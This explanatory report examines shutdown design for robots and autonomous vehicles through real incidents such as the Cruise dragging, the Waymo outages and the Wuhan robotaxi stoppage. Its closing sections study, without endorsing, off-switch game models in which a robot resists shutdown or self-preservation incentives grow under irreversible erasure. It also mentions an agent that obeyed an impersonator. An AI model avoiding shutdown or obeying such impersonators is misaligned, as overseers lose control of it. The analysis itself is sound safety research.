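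Some moments in a walking robot's stride are better for stopping than others. Ding and colleagues explain that a humanoid can slow down quickly with both feet on the floor, but generally has to finish its step first if one foot is in the air. Braking too hard can also throw the robot off balance by more than its software can correct.

The table shows what a set of exits might look like for a humanoid that moves crates from a shelf to a trolley.

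| Phase | Exit if the owner withdraws permission | Exit if a person comes too close |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the crate | Pull back the arms and stand still | Stop the arms and keep balancing |
| Lifting it off the shelf | Put it back | Stop lifting and keep hold of the crate |
| Walking with it | Finish the step, then lower the crate to the floor | Finish the step, stand still and keep hold of the crate |
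| Putting it on the trolley | Finish putting it down, then let go | Stop lowering it and keep hold of it |

Ending a task safely can require more movement, such as putting a crate back. Whoever approves the task must therefore also approve those movements, or the robot would have to make them without permission.

The robot's options also depend on what has failed. A robot with a broken gripper motor, for example, can't put a crate back on the shelf. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes systems that plan a separate fallback for each type of fault. Sometimes no good option is left. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes a minimal risk condition, which a vehicle reaches in response to a problem, from a safe state, because a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than people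 accept. A humanoid standing on a staircase with a crate might be in a minimal risk condition, but somebody should still clear the stairs below it.

Several of these exits keep the motors on, which is normally not allowed in an emergency stop. According to *Physical AI*, the current edition of IEC 60204-1 allows exceptions if keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and the machine monitors whether it is standing still. A humanoid holding a crate might qualify, but its designers would have to justify this in a risk assessment.

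A planned exit also depends on software that may be faulty or under an intruder's control. If the robot has not reached its exit state within, say, five seconds, a separate timer can limit the damage by triggering a simpler stop that the main computer cannot block. The robot may then drop the crate or fall. When setting the time limit, the designer has to weigh that risk against the risk of giving a hijacked robot more time.

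### When a shutdown gets stuck halfway

A robot that has only partly shut down can be more dangerous than one that is still working, because people may approach it. Its report that it is stationary should therefore be based on measurements from its brakes, motors and wheels. If the arms have locked but the base is still rolling, the next step is a cruder stop through a separate circuit, not a restart of the software that just failed.

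When a wipe is partly complete, the decision to continue depends on whether the theft is real. If one of three computers has destroyed its key and the alarm turns out to be false, the owner should cancel the other two commands if possible. If the theft is real, the owner should continue until all three computers have confirmed the wipe. In both cases the robot should stay on hold until someone has worked out which parts still have their software and settings.

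*Physical AI* treats removing the immediate danger, making the task possible again and resuming it as three separate steps. Restarting the computer does none of these by itself. After a restart, a robot that stopped while carrying a crate may have a record of holding it, although a worker has since taken it away. Or it may still be holding the crate but have no record of it, and open its gripper as part of its start-up routine. Before the robot resumes the task, it has to compare its records with what its sensors detect, and a person should check anything the sensors cannot detect.

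*Physical AI* notes that a robot needs a safe way to wait if human help will take longer than its safety margin allows. For a humanoid that is carrying a crate and has ten minutes of battery left, this probably means putting the crate on the floor and kneeling while it still has power.

### Withdrawing permission at random moments

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing a robot's permission at random points in its work and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. Software companies do something similar in chaos engineering, deliberately breaking parts of a running system. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review of the practice, describes how engineers define normal behaviour, predict the effect of a particular failure, cause that failure and compare the results. With robots, it is sensible to begin in simulation and then use a real robot with an unbreakable load and nobody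 nearby.

Random timing can reveal problems that designers did not think of, but it may take many attempts to hit a short phase. If a task lasts 60 seconds and its riskiest phase lasts 3, each random test has a 5 per cent chance of hitting that phase. To have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once, the tester needs:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 59 tests

For a phase of half a second, such as the gripper letting go, the number rises to about 360. Testers should therefore add deliberate tests around the start and end of each phase. The G1 monitor's developers did something similar in simulation. They sampled more densely where their network made mistakes, and reached nearly the same accuracy with about 40 per cent fewer simulated stops.

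Gill-Lakhowal advises recording for each test how quickly the withdrawal reached the motors, who approved the exit, and what permission the robot had at each point. The delay matters because a robot that reaches the right exit state two seconds late may already have hit someone.

Testers also need to check that they caused the failure they intended. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, introduced faults while a simulated arm picked up and moved a block. One test was supposed to delay the arm's view of the scene by 0.56 to 1.5 seconds. But the simulation had stored only half a second of history when the arm looked at the scene, so the delay was half a second at every setting. Without measuring the actual delay, Joy could have concluded that the arm tolerated a 1.5-second delay.

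Joy also compared a language model with a simple scripted program as the arm's planner. When the faults affected the arm's sensors, grip or reach, both completed the same 33 of 60 attempts. The sample was small and covered only one simulated task. Still, the result suggests that a more capable planner will not necessarily rescue an interrupted lift, since neither planner can undo the drop if the gripper has already lost the block.

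## Accidents in which a shutdown or automatic stop went wrong

Robot makers rarely publish what happened when a shutdown failed outside a test. Accidents involving driverless cars and rockets are better documented, because regulators can keep the vehicles off the road or on the ground until the operator has explained what happened. Neither is a perfect model for a robot, because a humanoid can stop but may fall over, whereas a car stays upright with its motor off and a rocket in flight cannot stop and wait. Successful stops also attract little attention, so a handful of accidents can show how shutdowns fail but not how often. Nobody is known to have wiped a machine in any of these accidents, so the effect of a wipe can only be inferred.

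### The car that moved off with a woman underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with one wheel and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

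*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Time after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The software wrongly infers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
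| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 s | The software registers a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

A GM Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over, a response that would have been reasonable after a light knock on the side. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent blamed three errors: the car misjudged where the woman was, where it was itself, and which part of it had hit her. Without them, it would have made an emergency stop.

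The car's data gave reason to suspect that it had hit a person. It had tracked a pedestrian until just before the impact, and it braked for an obstruction that might have been a person. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car then waited a twentieth of a second and moved.

Remote staff connected about three seconds after the car first stopped, and they could see and hear what had happened. A follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), concludes that the dragging could have been avoided entirely if the car had waited for their confirmation before moving again. The car would have blocked a lane while it waited, and Koopman suspects that public anger about robotaxis blocking traffic may have pushed the designers towards having it move quickly. The car could have dragged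 the pedestrian for up to 100 feet, and it stopped sooner only because her body made the wheel slip.

A hold would not have prevented the first impact, but Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

A wipe would have protected nobody and would probably have destroyed the sensor data behind Exponent's timeline. The car sent its remote staff a 3-second clip and a 14-second clip, neither of which showed the dragging. Other data at the remote centre showed that the car had pulled forward, and Cruise's crisis team found that data about six hours after the accident. After a wipe, investigators would still have known that the car moved, but they might never have learned why.

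California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason was the state motor vehicle department's statement that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles, and its chief executive resigned. Without suggesting that anyone deleted the car's data, Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Once a robot has injured someone, wiping it should therefore require the consent of somebody outside the company.

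### The rocket that was flying normally

In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Electron, a small rocket built by Rocket Lab, although the rocket was working as planned. Four minutes after lift-off from New Zealand, when the rocket was at an altitude of 224 kilometres, a contractor's ground equipment temporarily lost contact with it. The officials followed their standard procedure for lost data, according to the company's statement in NASA Watch's *Rocket Lab Completes Post-Flight Analysis*. The rocket's termination system shuts down the engines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017), and Electron never reached orbit.

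This was a false trip, but the officials did not necessarily make a bad decision. They had lost the data they used to track the rocket and could not rule out that it had left its course. Rocket Lab's own receivers were still picking up data that showed a normal flight, but the officials were not relying on those receivers. The fault was in a device that translated radio signals into data for the officials. Peter Beck, the company's founder, blamed "an incorrect tick box", SpaceNews reports.

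Giving the officials Rocket Lab's data might have saved the flight. But the company badly wanted its rocket to reach orbit, so the officials would have been right to be wary of relying on that data alone. A second receiver, set up by different people, would be a better check.

The rocket could not pause in flight, but in a warehouse, where carts can stop and wait, the same false alarm would have delayed work for a few minutes while a technician corrected the setting.

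The rocket was lost, but someone had recorded the raw radio signals on launch day. When investigators replayed them through correctly configured equipment, the problem disappeared, according to the NZ Herald. This is unusually good evidence for the cause, even though it comes from a company with an interest in clearing its rocket. A recording of the translated data would have been much less useful, because the faulty device had already lost the information.

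If the officials had suspected an intruder and wiped the ground computers, the raw recording would have been lost, and Rocket Lab might have spent months looking for a fault in a healthy rocket. With the recording, it corrected its procedures and made no major changes to the hardware. A robot should likewise store some raw sensor data as well as its software's conclusions. If the log contains only "obstacle detected", nobody can find out later whether the obstacle was a person or a strip of plastic.

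### The rocket that broke up too late

SpaceX's Starship left its planned path during its first full test flight on 20 April 2023. Leaking propellant had cut the connection to the booster's main flight computer, which ended communication with most of the engines, according to a company statement relayed by techyes' *Spacex starship orbital flight test faa hold*. An automatic safety system then ordered the rocket's destruction. The rocket should have broken up almost at once, but it took about 40 seconds, by the estimate of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. It broke up 237 seconds after launch.

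Nobody seriously disputes the decision to destroy the rocket, which was out of control. The safety system detected this automatically. SpaceX says all the detonators fired as expected, which suggests the structure held together longer than the designers had planned. When Aerospace America examined the failure, there was still no official public account of how the system should have worked or what had gone wrong.

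The FAA, the US aviation regulator, closed its investigation in September 2023 with a list of 63 corrective actions, Travel Tomorrow reports. SpaceX had to prevent leaks and fires, redesign the launch pad, and further analyse and test its safety-critical systems, including the one that had acted too slowly.

For a robot, a delay of 40 seconds would defeat the purpose of a kill switch. The warehouse cart from the earlier examples, rolling at 1.5 metres per second, would cover:

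1.5 metres per second × 40 seconds = 60 metres

The longest acceptable silence for that cart was 3.5 seconds with a person standing 6 metres away. A factory test that checked only whether the red button opens a relay could easily miss such a delay, just as a test of detonators does not prove that a rocket will break up. Testers need to time the whole sequence, from the press of the button to the robot's last movement, with its heaviest load and worn brakes.

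SpaceX did not have a reversible shutdown available either. Turning off the engines would have been the mildest option, but the order might not have reached them through the damaged connection. Erasing the rocket's computers would not have changed where the debris fell, and it could have removed data about the delay. An explosion may destroy that data anyway, so investigators depend heavily on what a rocket transmits before it breaks up. Similarly, if a robot burns out its own memory chips and they hold the only log, nobody can check afterwards whether it stopped before destroying them.

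### Hundreds of requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars could also ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

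A small shortage of staff can produce long waits. Suppose 30 people each answer three requests a minute, or 90 in total, and the cars send 80. Hardly any car waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 120, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the next car in line has to wait:

600 ÷ 90 ≈ 6.7 minutes

These figures are invented, but they show why a system that works well on ordinary days can fail suddenly. Each car's request was reasonable, but no car could take into account that hundreds of others were also sending requests.

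Fast Company, an American business magazine, later studied the city's records. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of the magazine's findings, says that robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times that day, for a total of more than 53 hours. Some of those stops may have been ordinary traffic jams. People had to remove about 60 cars by hand. One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters by several minutes on their way to the burning substation. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone.

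The cars were already waiting, and the problem was where they had stopped. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It also updated the software so that cars would cross junctions with dark traffic signals more decisively.

Pulling over was right in this case but badly wrong in Cruise's, mainly because the Cruise car had just hit something. After a collision, a robot should stay where it is until someone has confirmed that nobody is trapped or underneath it. If it has touched nothing and its sensors work, it should normally move out of the way before it stops. For example, a delivery robot that loses its connection in a hospital corridor should move to the wall so that it doesn't block the route to the operating theatre.

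A wipe would have made the gridlock much worse, because a car without its driving software cannot pull over. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that each robotaxi delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve, GSMinfo reports. At that rate, the 60 cars took about 20 hours of work. If a wipe had disabled 500 cars, clearing them would have taken:

500 × 20 minutes ≈ 167 hours

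Even 20 crews working at the same time would have needed more than eight hours. The wipe would also have erased records of what each car had detected before it asked for help. Waymo needed those records to decide when its cars could safely proceed without asking.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

More than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. They could open the doors but were afraid to get out. Some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's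 *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

A screen in one car showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before getting through. Fleet owners should therefore plan for everyone needing help at once, as in San Francisco.

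The reason the cars stopped is still uncertain. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says that they lost their connection to Baidu's servers, which made them stop automatically where they were, and that other vehicles then rear-ended some of them. Carscoops (2026) puts the number of stopped cars at around 200 and cites an unnamed source who said that Baidu's engineers had ordered them to stop and collect data. In July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

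If the connection failed, this was a false trip across a whole fleet. The cars had detected only the loss of connection to their servers. Unless something else had also failed, their cameras, brakes and steering still worked, and they could have left the traffic lanes. Stopping in a fast lane is dangerous even if the car brakes gently. At 80 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 75 metres to stop behind a stationary car.

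If engineers gave the order, an attempt to preserve evidence created the danger. An emergency stop should reach every machine at once, but collecting data is rarely that urgent. The engineers could have made five cars pull over, checked the result two minutes later and then moved on to the next five. At that pace, 100 cars would have taken 40 minutes, and a mistake in the first batch would have affected only five.

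A wipe would have destroyed the best evidence for deciding between the two accounts. Baidu's servers should have a record of any command the engineers sent, and each car's log should show whether the connection dropped before it stopped. Either record could mislead on its own. For example, if the servers' log contained no command, it might be because nobody sent one or because the log was incomplete.

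In response to the stoppage, Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi licences and ordered an industry safety review, which ended in late June. A draft national standard now requires self-driving systems to cope by themselves when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Apollo Go resumed service in three districts of Wuhan in August, about four months after the cars stopped.

### Empty batteries and flooded streets

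A hold uses power if the robot's computers, sensors or motors stay on. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Suppose a waiting car uses 2 kilowatts for its computers and air conditioning and has 9 kilowatt-hours left. It can wait for:

9 ÷ 2 = 4.5 hours

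After that, remote staff can no longer move it. A humanoid that stands still with its motors on has a similar deadline.

The surroundings can also change during a hold. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there at about 11 a.m. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one car that had stopped in a flooded crossing and another that stood in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that a third was disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. Staying still in rising water is unsafe, and telling a passenger to stay inside could become dangerous.

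Earlier that year, a Waymo car had made the opposite mistake and driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May and then changed their software. It is not known whether that change made the cars in San Francisco stop more readily. A car that stops at the first sign of water will often block a road that was safe to cross. Raising the depth at which it stops would make this less common, but the car would then sometimes drive in too deep. Measuring the depth more accurately would reduce both errors.

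In both cases, erasing the cars' data would have made them harder to move and would not have helped with the water or the empty batteries. The logs would be worth keeping because they could show how deep the software estimated the water to be and how much charge a car had when it began waiting.

### Keeping a record of the last few minutes

A robot can lose evidence of an accident even if nobody wipes its data. Cutting the power clears its working memory. Leaving it on also carries a risk, because many recording systems overwrite their oldest data when they run out of space, and new footage may replace footage of the accident. Koopman found no sign that Cruise had a methodical plan for preserving evidence such as the car's configuration and communication logs, beyond downloading data from the vehicle.

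An emergency stop should therefore also save the last few minutes to a protected part of the storage. The file need not be large. For a humanoid with 43 joints, recording three measurements of 4 bytes per joint, a thousand times a second for five minutes, takes:

43 × 3 × 4 × 1,000 × 300 ≈ 155 million bytes

Compressed video from one camera, at 5 million bits per second, adds about 190 million bytes. Together they fill roughly half a per cent of the 64 gigabytes built into a Jetson AGX Orin. The recorder must not delay the stop, so it should write to permanent storage continuously and use the emergency signal only to protect data already saved. The owner should also block software updates until investigators have copied the data, because an update could replace the program that caused the accident.

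An owner who fears theft may still want a wipe. The accident record can survive the wipe if the robot encrypts it separately, using a public key whose private key an investigator holds. A thief who takes the robot apart finds no key that opens the record, and destroying the robot's other keys leaves the record intact. The owner of a military robot might leave out the video and keep only the commands and joint movements, which reveal much less about where the robot has been.

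The records also need accurate timestamps, especially if some come from the robot and others from a server. In the Cruise reports, Koopman found that the times given for when the other driver's car stopped differed by as much as 0.6 seconds, twelve times as long as the robotaxi paused before it drove on. If the clocks on a robot and its server disagreed by that much, investigators could not tell whether a stop command arrived before or after the robot moved.

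## Whether an irreversible kill switch makes robots safer

Wiping the robots would not have protected anyone in those accidents. The case for an irreversible kill switch rests on other dangers: software that ignores a stop command, capture by an enemy, and malicious code that might run again. Irreversibility adds almost no protection against faulty software, but it can be worth having on a robot that an enemy might capture.

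### Faulty software

A stop command can fail if the software that should obey it is faulty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a numerical model. An AI system can choose a safe action, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system counts the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, including a shutdown. The human loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the system does more harm than good on average.

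Carey then adds a fixed override that the system cannot refuse. The human orders the safe action and shuts the system down if it does anything else. The average result becomes:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The override can work even if the rest of the software contains errors, as long as the small module that carries it out is correct. But this benefit is lost if the faulty system can avoid the situations in which the override works.

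This model does not require erasure. A relay that cuts the motors' power, combined with spring-applied brakes, is just as independent of the main software, and a technician can close the relay again. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that an AI model's output becomes an action only through the program that carries it out. A robot also needs powered motors to act, so a command to keep walking has no effect once the relay has opened.

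Shutdown equipment that runs on software can itself be attacked. Perez describes malicious software, later named Triton, that investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. It could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. The incident is a good reason to build a robot's stop from simple circuits with no program to alter, but such a stop can still be reversible.

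### Capture

The best argument for an irreversible kill switch is that a reversible hold protects a captured robot's data only until someone unlocks it. The secure chip may protect the encryption key today, but a laboratory could find a flaw in the chip years later. The captor could also deceive, bribe or threaten the owner into unlocking the robot, which the owner cannot do once the chip has destroyed the key.

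How much a wipe helps depends on whether copies of the data survive elsewhere. Suppose a captor has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into the locked chip and, independently, a 30 per cent chance of stealing the same data from a backup. With a hold, the chance that he gets the data is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 34%

If there is a backup, a wipe reduces the risk only to 30 per cent, so the owner would do better to protect the backup. If the robot holds the only copy, a wipe reduces the risk from 5 per cent to zero, assuming it works. In both cases the captor still gets the motors, sensors and other hardware to study or reuse.

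### Malicious code

After an intrusion, the owner wants the altered software never to run again. A hold leaves that software in place, and it could run again if somebody released the robot by mistake. A wipe removes the software, but not any changes to the motor controllers' programs. If the owner reinstalls the same version, the flaw that let the intruder in returns with it.

Other robots of the same model probably have that flaw too, and wiping one robot does little to protect the rest. Vermeer and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a weakness common to many robots to control them at scale, and that a single software update could make millions of robots dangerous. Perez adds that an AI agent's scheduled tasks, and instructions it has already sent to other systems, may continue after the agent stops.

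A safer sequence is to hold the robot, copy the evidence of the intrusion, fix the flaw and then erase and reinstall the software. The wipe becomes part of an ordinary repair, so nobody has to decide on it in an emergency. Even Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, say that anyone designing a halt must consider how to reverse it once safety is assured.

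### Testing a switch that works only once

A factory can test its red buttons every morning, but a full test of an irreversible switch costs at least the robot's data and sometimes its hardware. Less frequent testing makes the switch less reliable, because a broken part can go unnoticed until someone needs it. If failures occur at a low, steady rate, the average chance that the switch is broken is roughly:

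failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

Suppose 2 per cent of switches break each year. With monthly tests, the chance that a switch is broken when someone needs it is about 1 in 1,200. If nobody tests the switch during the robot's five-year life, that chance averages 1 in 20.

This objection is strongest against circuits that burn out memory chips, since each test destroys a unit. It is much weaker against cryptographic erase, because a technician can load a test key, encrypt sample files with it, trigger the wipe and check that the robot can no longer read them. This tests the trigger, the wiring and the chip without ruining the robot, though it does not prove that no copy of the real key exists.

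An emergency mechanism may activate in a real emergency and still fail. In 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The US Chemical Safety Board later concluded that an emergency ram, designed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well, had probably activated that night. But the pipe had buckled, and the ram punctured it instead, which sent much more oil and gas towards the surface, according to the construction magazine ENR. A well is very different from a robot, but a kill switch that works on a workbench may likewise fail in a badly damaged robot.

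### Why operators hesitate

People often fail to use even a stop that is easy to reverse. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

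Fear of an irreversible loss could make people hesitate more, although direct evidence is hard to find. Critics accused TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, of hesitating to cool a reactor with seawater because the salt could make it unusable. According to TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater*, cooling was urgent and the company chose seawater despite the risk to the reactor. TEPCO has an interest in this version, so the case is at best weak evidence either way.

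Hesitation can also be rational. In the earlier cost example, an operator who could hold the robot should do so once p, the chance of danger, exceeded about 0.5 per cent. If the only available switch wipes the robot, the operator should wait until continuing costs as much as wiping:

1000p = 100 − 90p, so p ≈ 9%

The irreversible switch therefore makes it reasonable to leave the robot running at a risk about 18 times as high. After a single alarm, when the chance of danger was 1 per cent, the operator would do nothing. A separate hold solves this problem by letting the operator stop the robot early and decide about the wipe later.

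Owners also have more reason to hide or lock a switch if pressing it by mistake does a lot of damage. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would make riders fall by pressing them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. An owner who might lose a robot's data to a prank would probably be at least as cautious.

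Training may help. After the death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, someone pressed the button within about two minutes, though one rescue does not prove that the campaign worked. People can easily practise using a stop that does no lasting damage, but operators of an irreversible switch would need a realistic training mode that does not erase the real data.

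### Neglecting other safeguards

An owner who trusts a kill switch too much may spend less on fences, sensors and secure software. Suppose such safeguards would reduce the number of dangerous situations from ten a year to one, and an ordinary stop fails in 5 per cent of them. The expected number of failures is 0.05 a year with the safeguards and 0.5 without them. Even if the owner replaces the safeguards with a kill switch that fails only 1 per cent of the time, the result is:

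10 × 0.01 = 0.1 failures a year

This is still twice the number with the ordinary stop and the safeguards. The figures are invented, and there is less evidence for this objection than for the other two. It also applies to reversible switches, though a promise to destroy a dangerous robot may reassure buyers more than a promise to pause it.

According to Vermeer and colleagues, the most effective measures are designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines, requiring minimum levels of security and banning the riskiest combinations of capabilities. A robot that can't open doors or lift heavy objects is less dangerous under an intruder's control, even if every switch fails.

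Many AI systems seem to lack any usable stop, reversible or not. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible but was absent, the missing element was mostly a technical means of stopping the system in cases of physical harm, and someone with the authority to stop it in cases of economic or social harm. Reported incidents are not a random sample, and language models can misclassify them, but the pattern suggests that adding ordinary stops should come before making existing ones irreversible.

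### The off-switch game

A robot that can plan may take its own off switch into account. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a robot would let a human switch it off. It quotes co-author Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, as saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot with no survival instinct could therefore resist shutdown because being off would prevent it from finishing its task.

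*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three principles behind a model of a robot that tries to do what is best for a human. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The robot moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

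Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of old papers. There is an 80 per cent chance that the owner wants them gone, which makes the action worth +10, and a 20 per cent chance that they are important, which makes it worth −20. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it defers to an owner who never makes a mistake, the owner allows the good action and blocks the bad one:

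0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth 4 more because it avoids a 20 per cent chance of losing 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The robot doesn't need a special rule to accept shutdown, because it can infer that the action would have been harmful when the owner presses the switch.

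### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the papers are rubbish or important. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is still better than acting if e is below one third. Above that, a robot that wants to help the owner does better by ignoring the switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car.

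Their own model of human error is more realistic than a fixed e, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the human allows an action worth U is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β))

Here a larger β means a less rational human. With β = 10, the owner allows the useful clear-out 73 per cent of the time and the harmful one 12 per cent. Deferring is then worth about 5.4, still more than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about human error and the robot's beliefs as typically unrealistic, so it extends the result to any pattern of error and any beliefs.

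An overconfident robot is much less willing to defer. If it is 99 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it acts when the human's error rate, e, is above about 2 per cent. If it is completely certain, it acts when there is any chance of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, with an imperfect human, a robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain.

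Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that benefit more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Adding a cost for erasure

The original game does not distinguish between a hold and a wipe. As an extension, suppose the robot has goals of its own as well as the human's, and that erasure costs those goals an amount c. With an owner who never makes a mistake, the robot expects to be erased 20 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth:

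8 − 0.2c

This is better than acting only if c is below 20. If the owner makes mistakes, the robot is also erased when its proposal was good, and the value falls to:

8 − 12e − (0.2 + 0.6e)c

The table shows the value of deferring for three error rates. Acting is worth 4 at all three, assuming a robot that bypasses the switch escapes erasure.

| Owner's error rate | No cost (c = 0) | Small cost (c = 5) | Large cost (c = 20) |
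|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 4 | −0.8 |

With a 10 per cent error rate, the robot stops deferring at a loss of about 11 instead of 20. An irreversible switch therefore gives this kind of robot more reason to avoid shutdown, particularly if it expects people to make mistakes.

The result depends on whose loss c represents. If only the owner loses from erasure, for example because the robot has to relearn the layout of the house, a rational owner takes this into account before pressing the switch, so the robot can still leave the decision to the owner. The problem arises when the robot values its own continuation separately from the owner's interests.

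The problem also arises only if the robot has some way to avoid the switch. A separate power relay makes avoidance harder, but a capable robot might still stay out of range or hide information that would lead someone to press the switch. Designers therefore have reason to keep the relay out of the robot's control and to limit what is lost in a shutdown.

### Objections to the game

The game covers a single decision. It assumes that the human knows whether the action is good, that asking the human does not reduce the value of the outcome, and that the robot can learn only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. If asking the owner of the papers reduced the value of the outcome by more than 4, the robot would do better to act without asking,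 even if the owner never erred.

The robot must also recognise who is authorised to give it orders. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. If the agent had gone into a hold and refused the other orders, the owner could have restarted it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result applies only to an AI that already tries to satisfy a human's preferences, and nobody knows how to build one reliably. This matters because a system with Carey's sign error still learns from the human but draws the wrong conclusions, so it has no incentive to obey.

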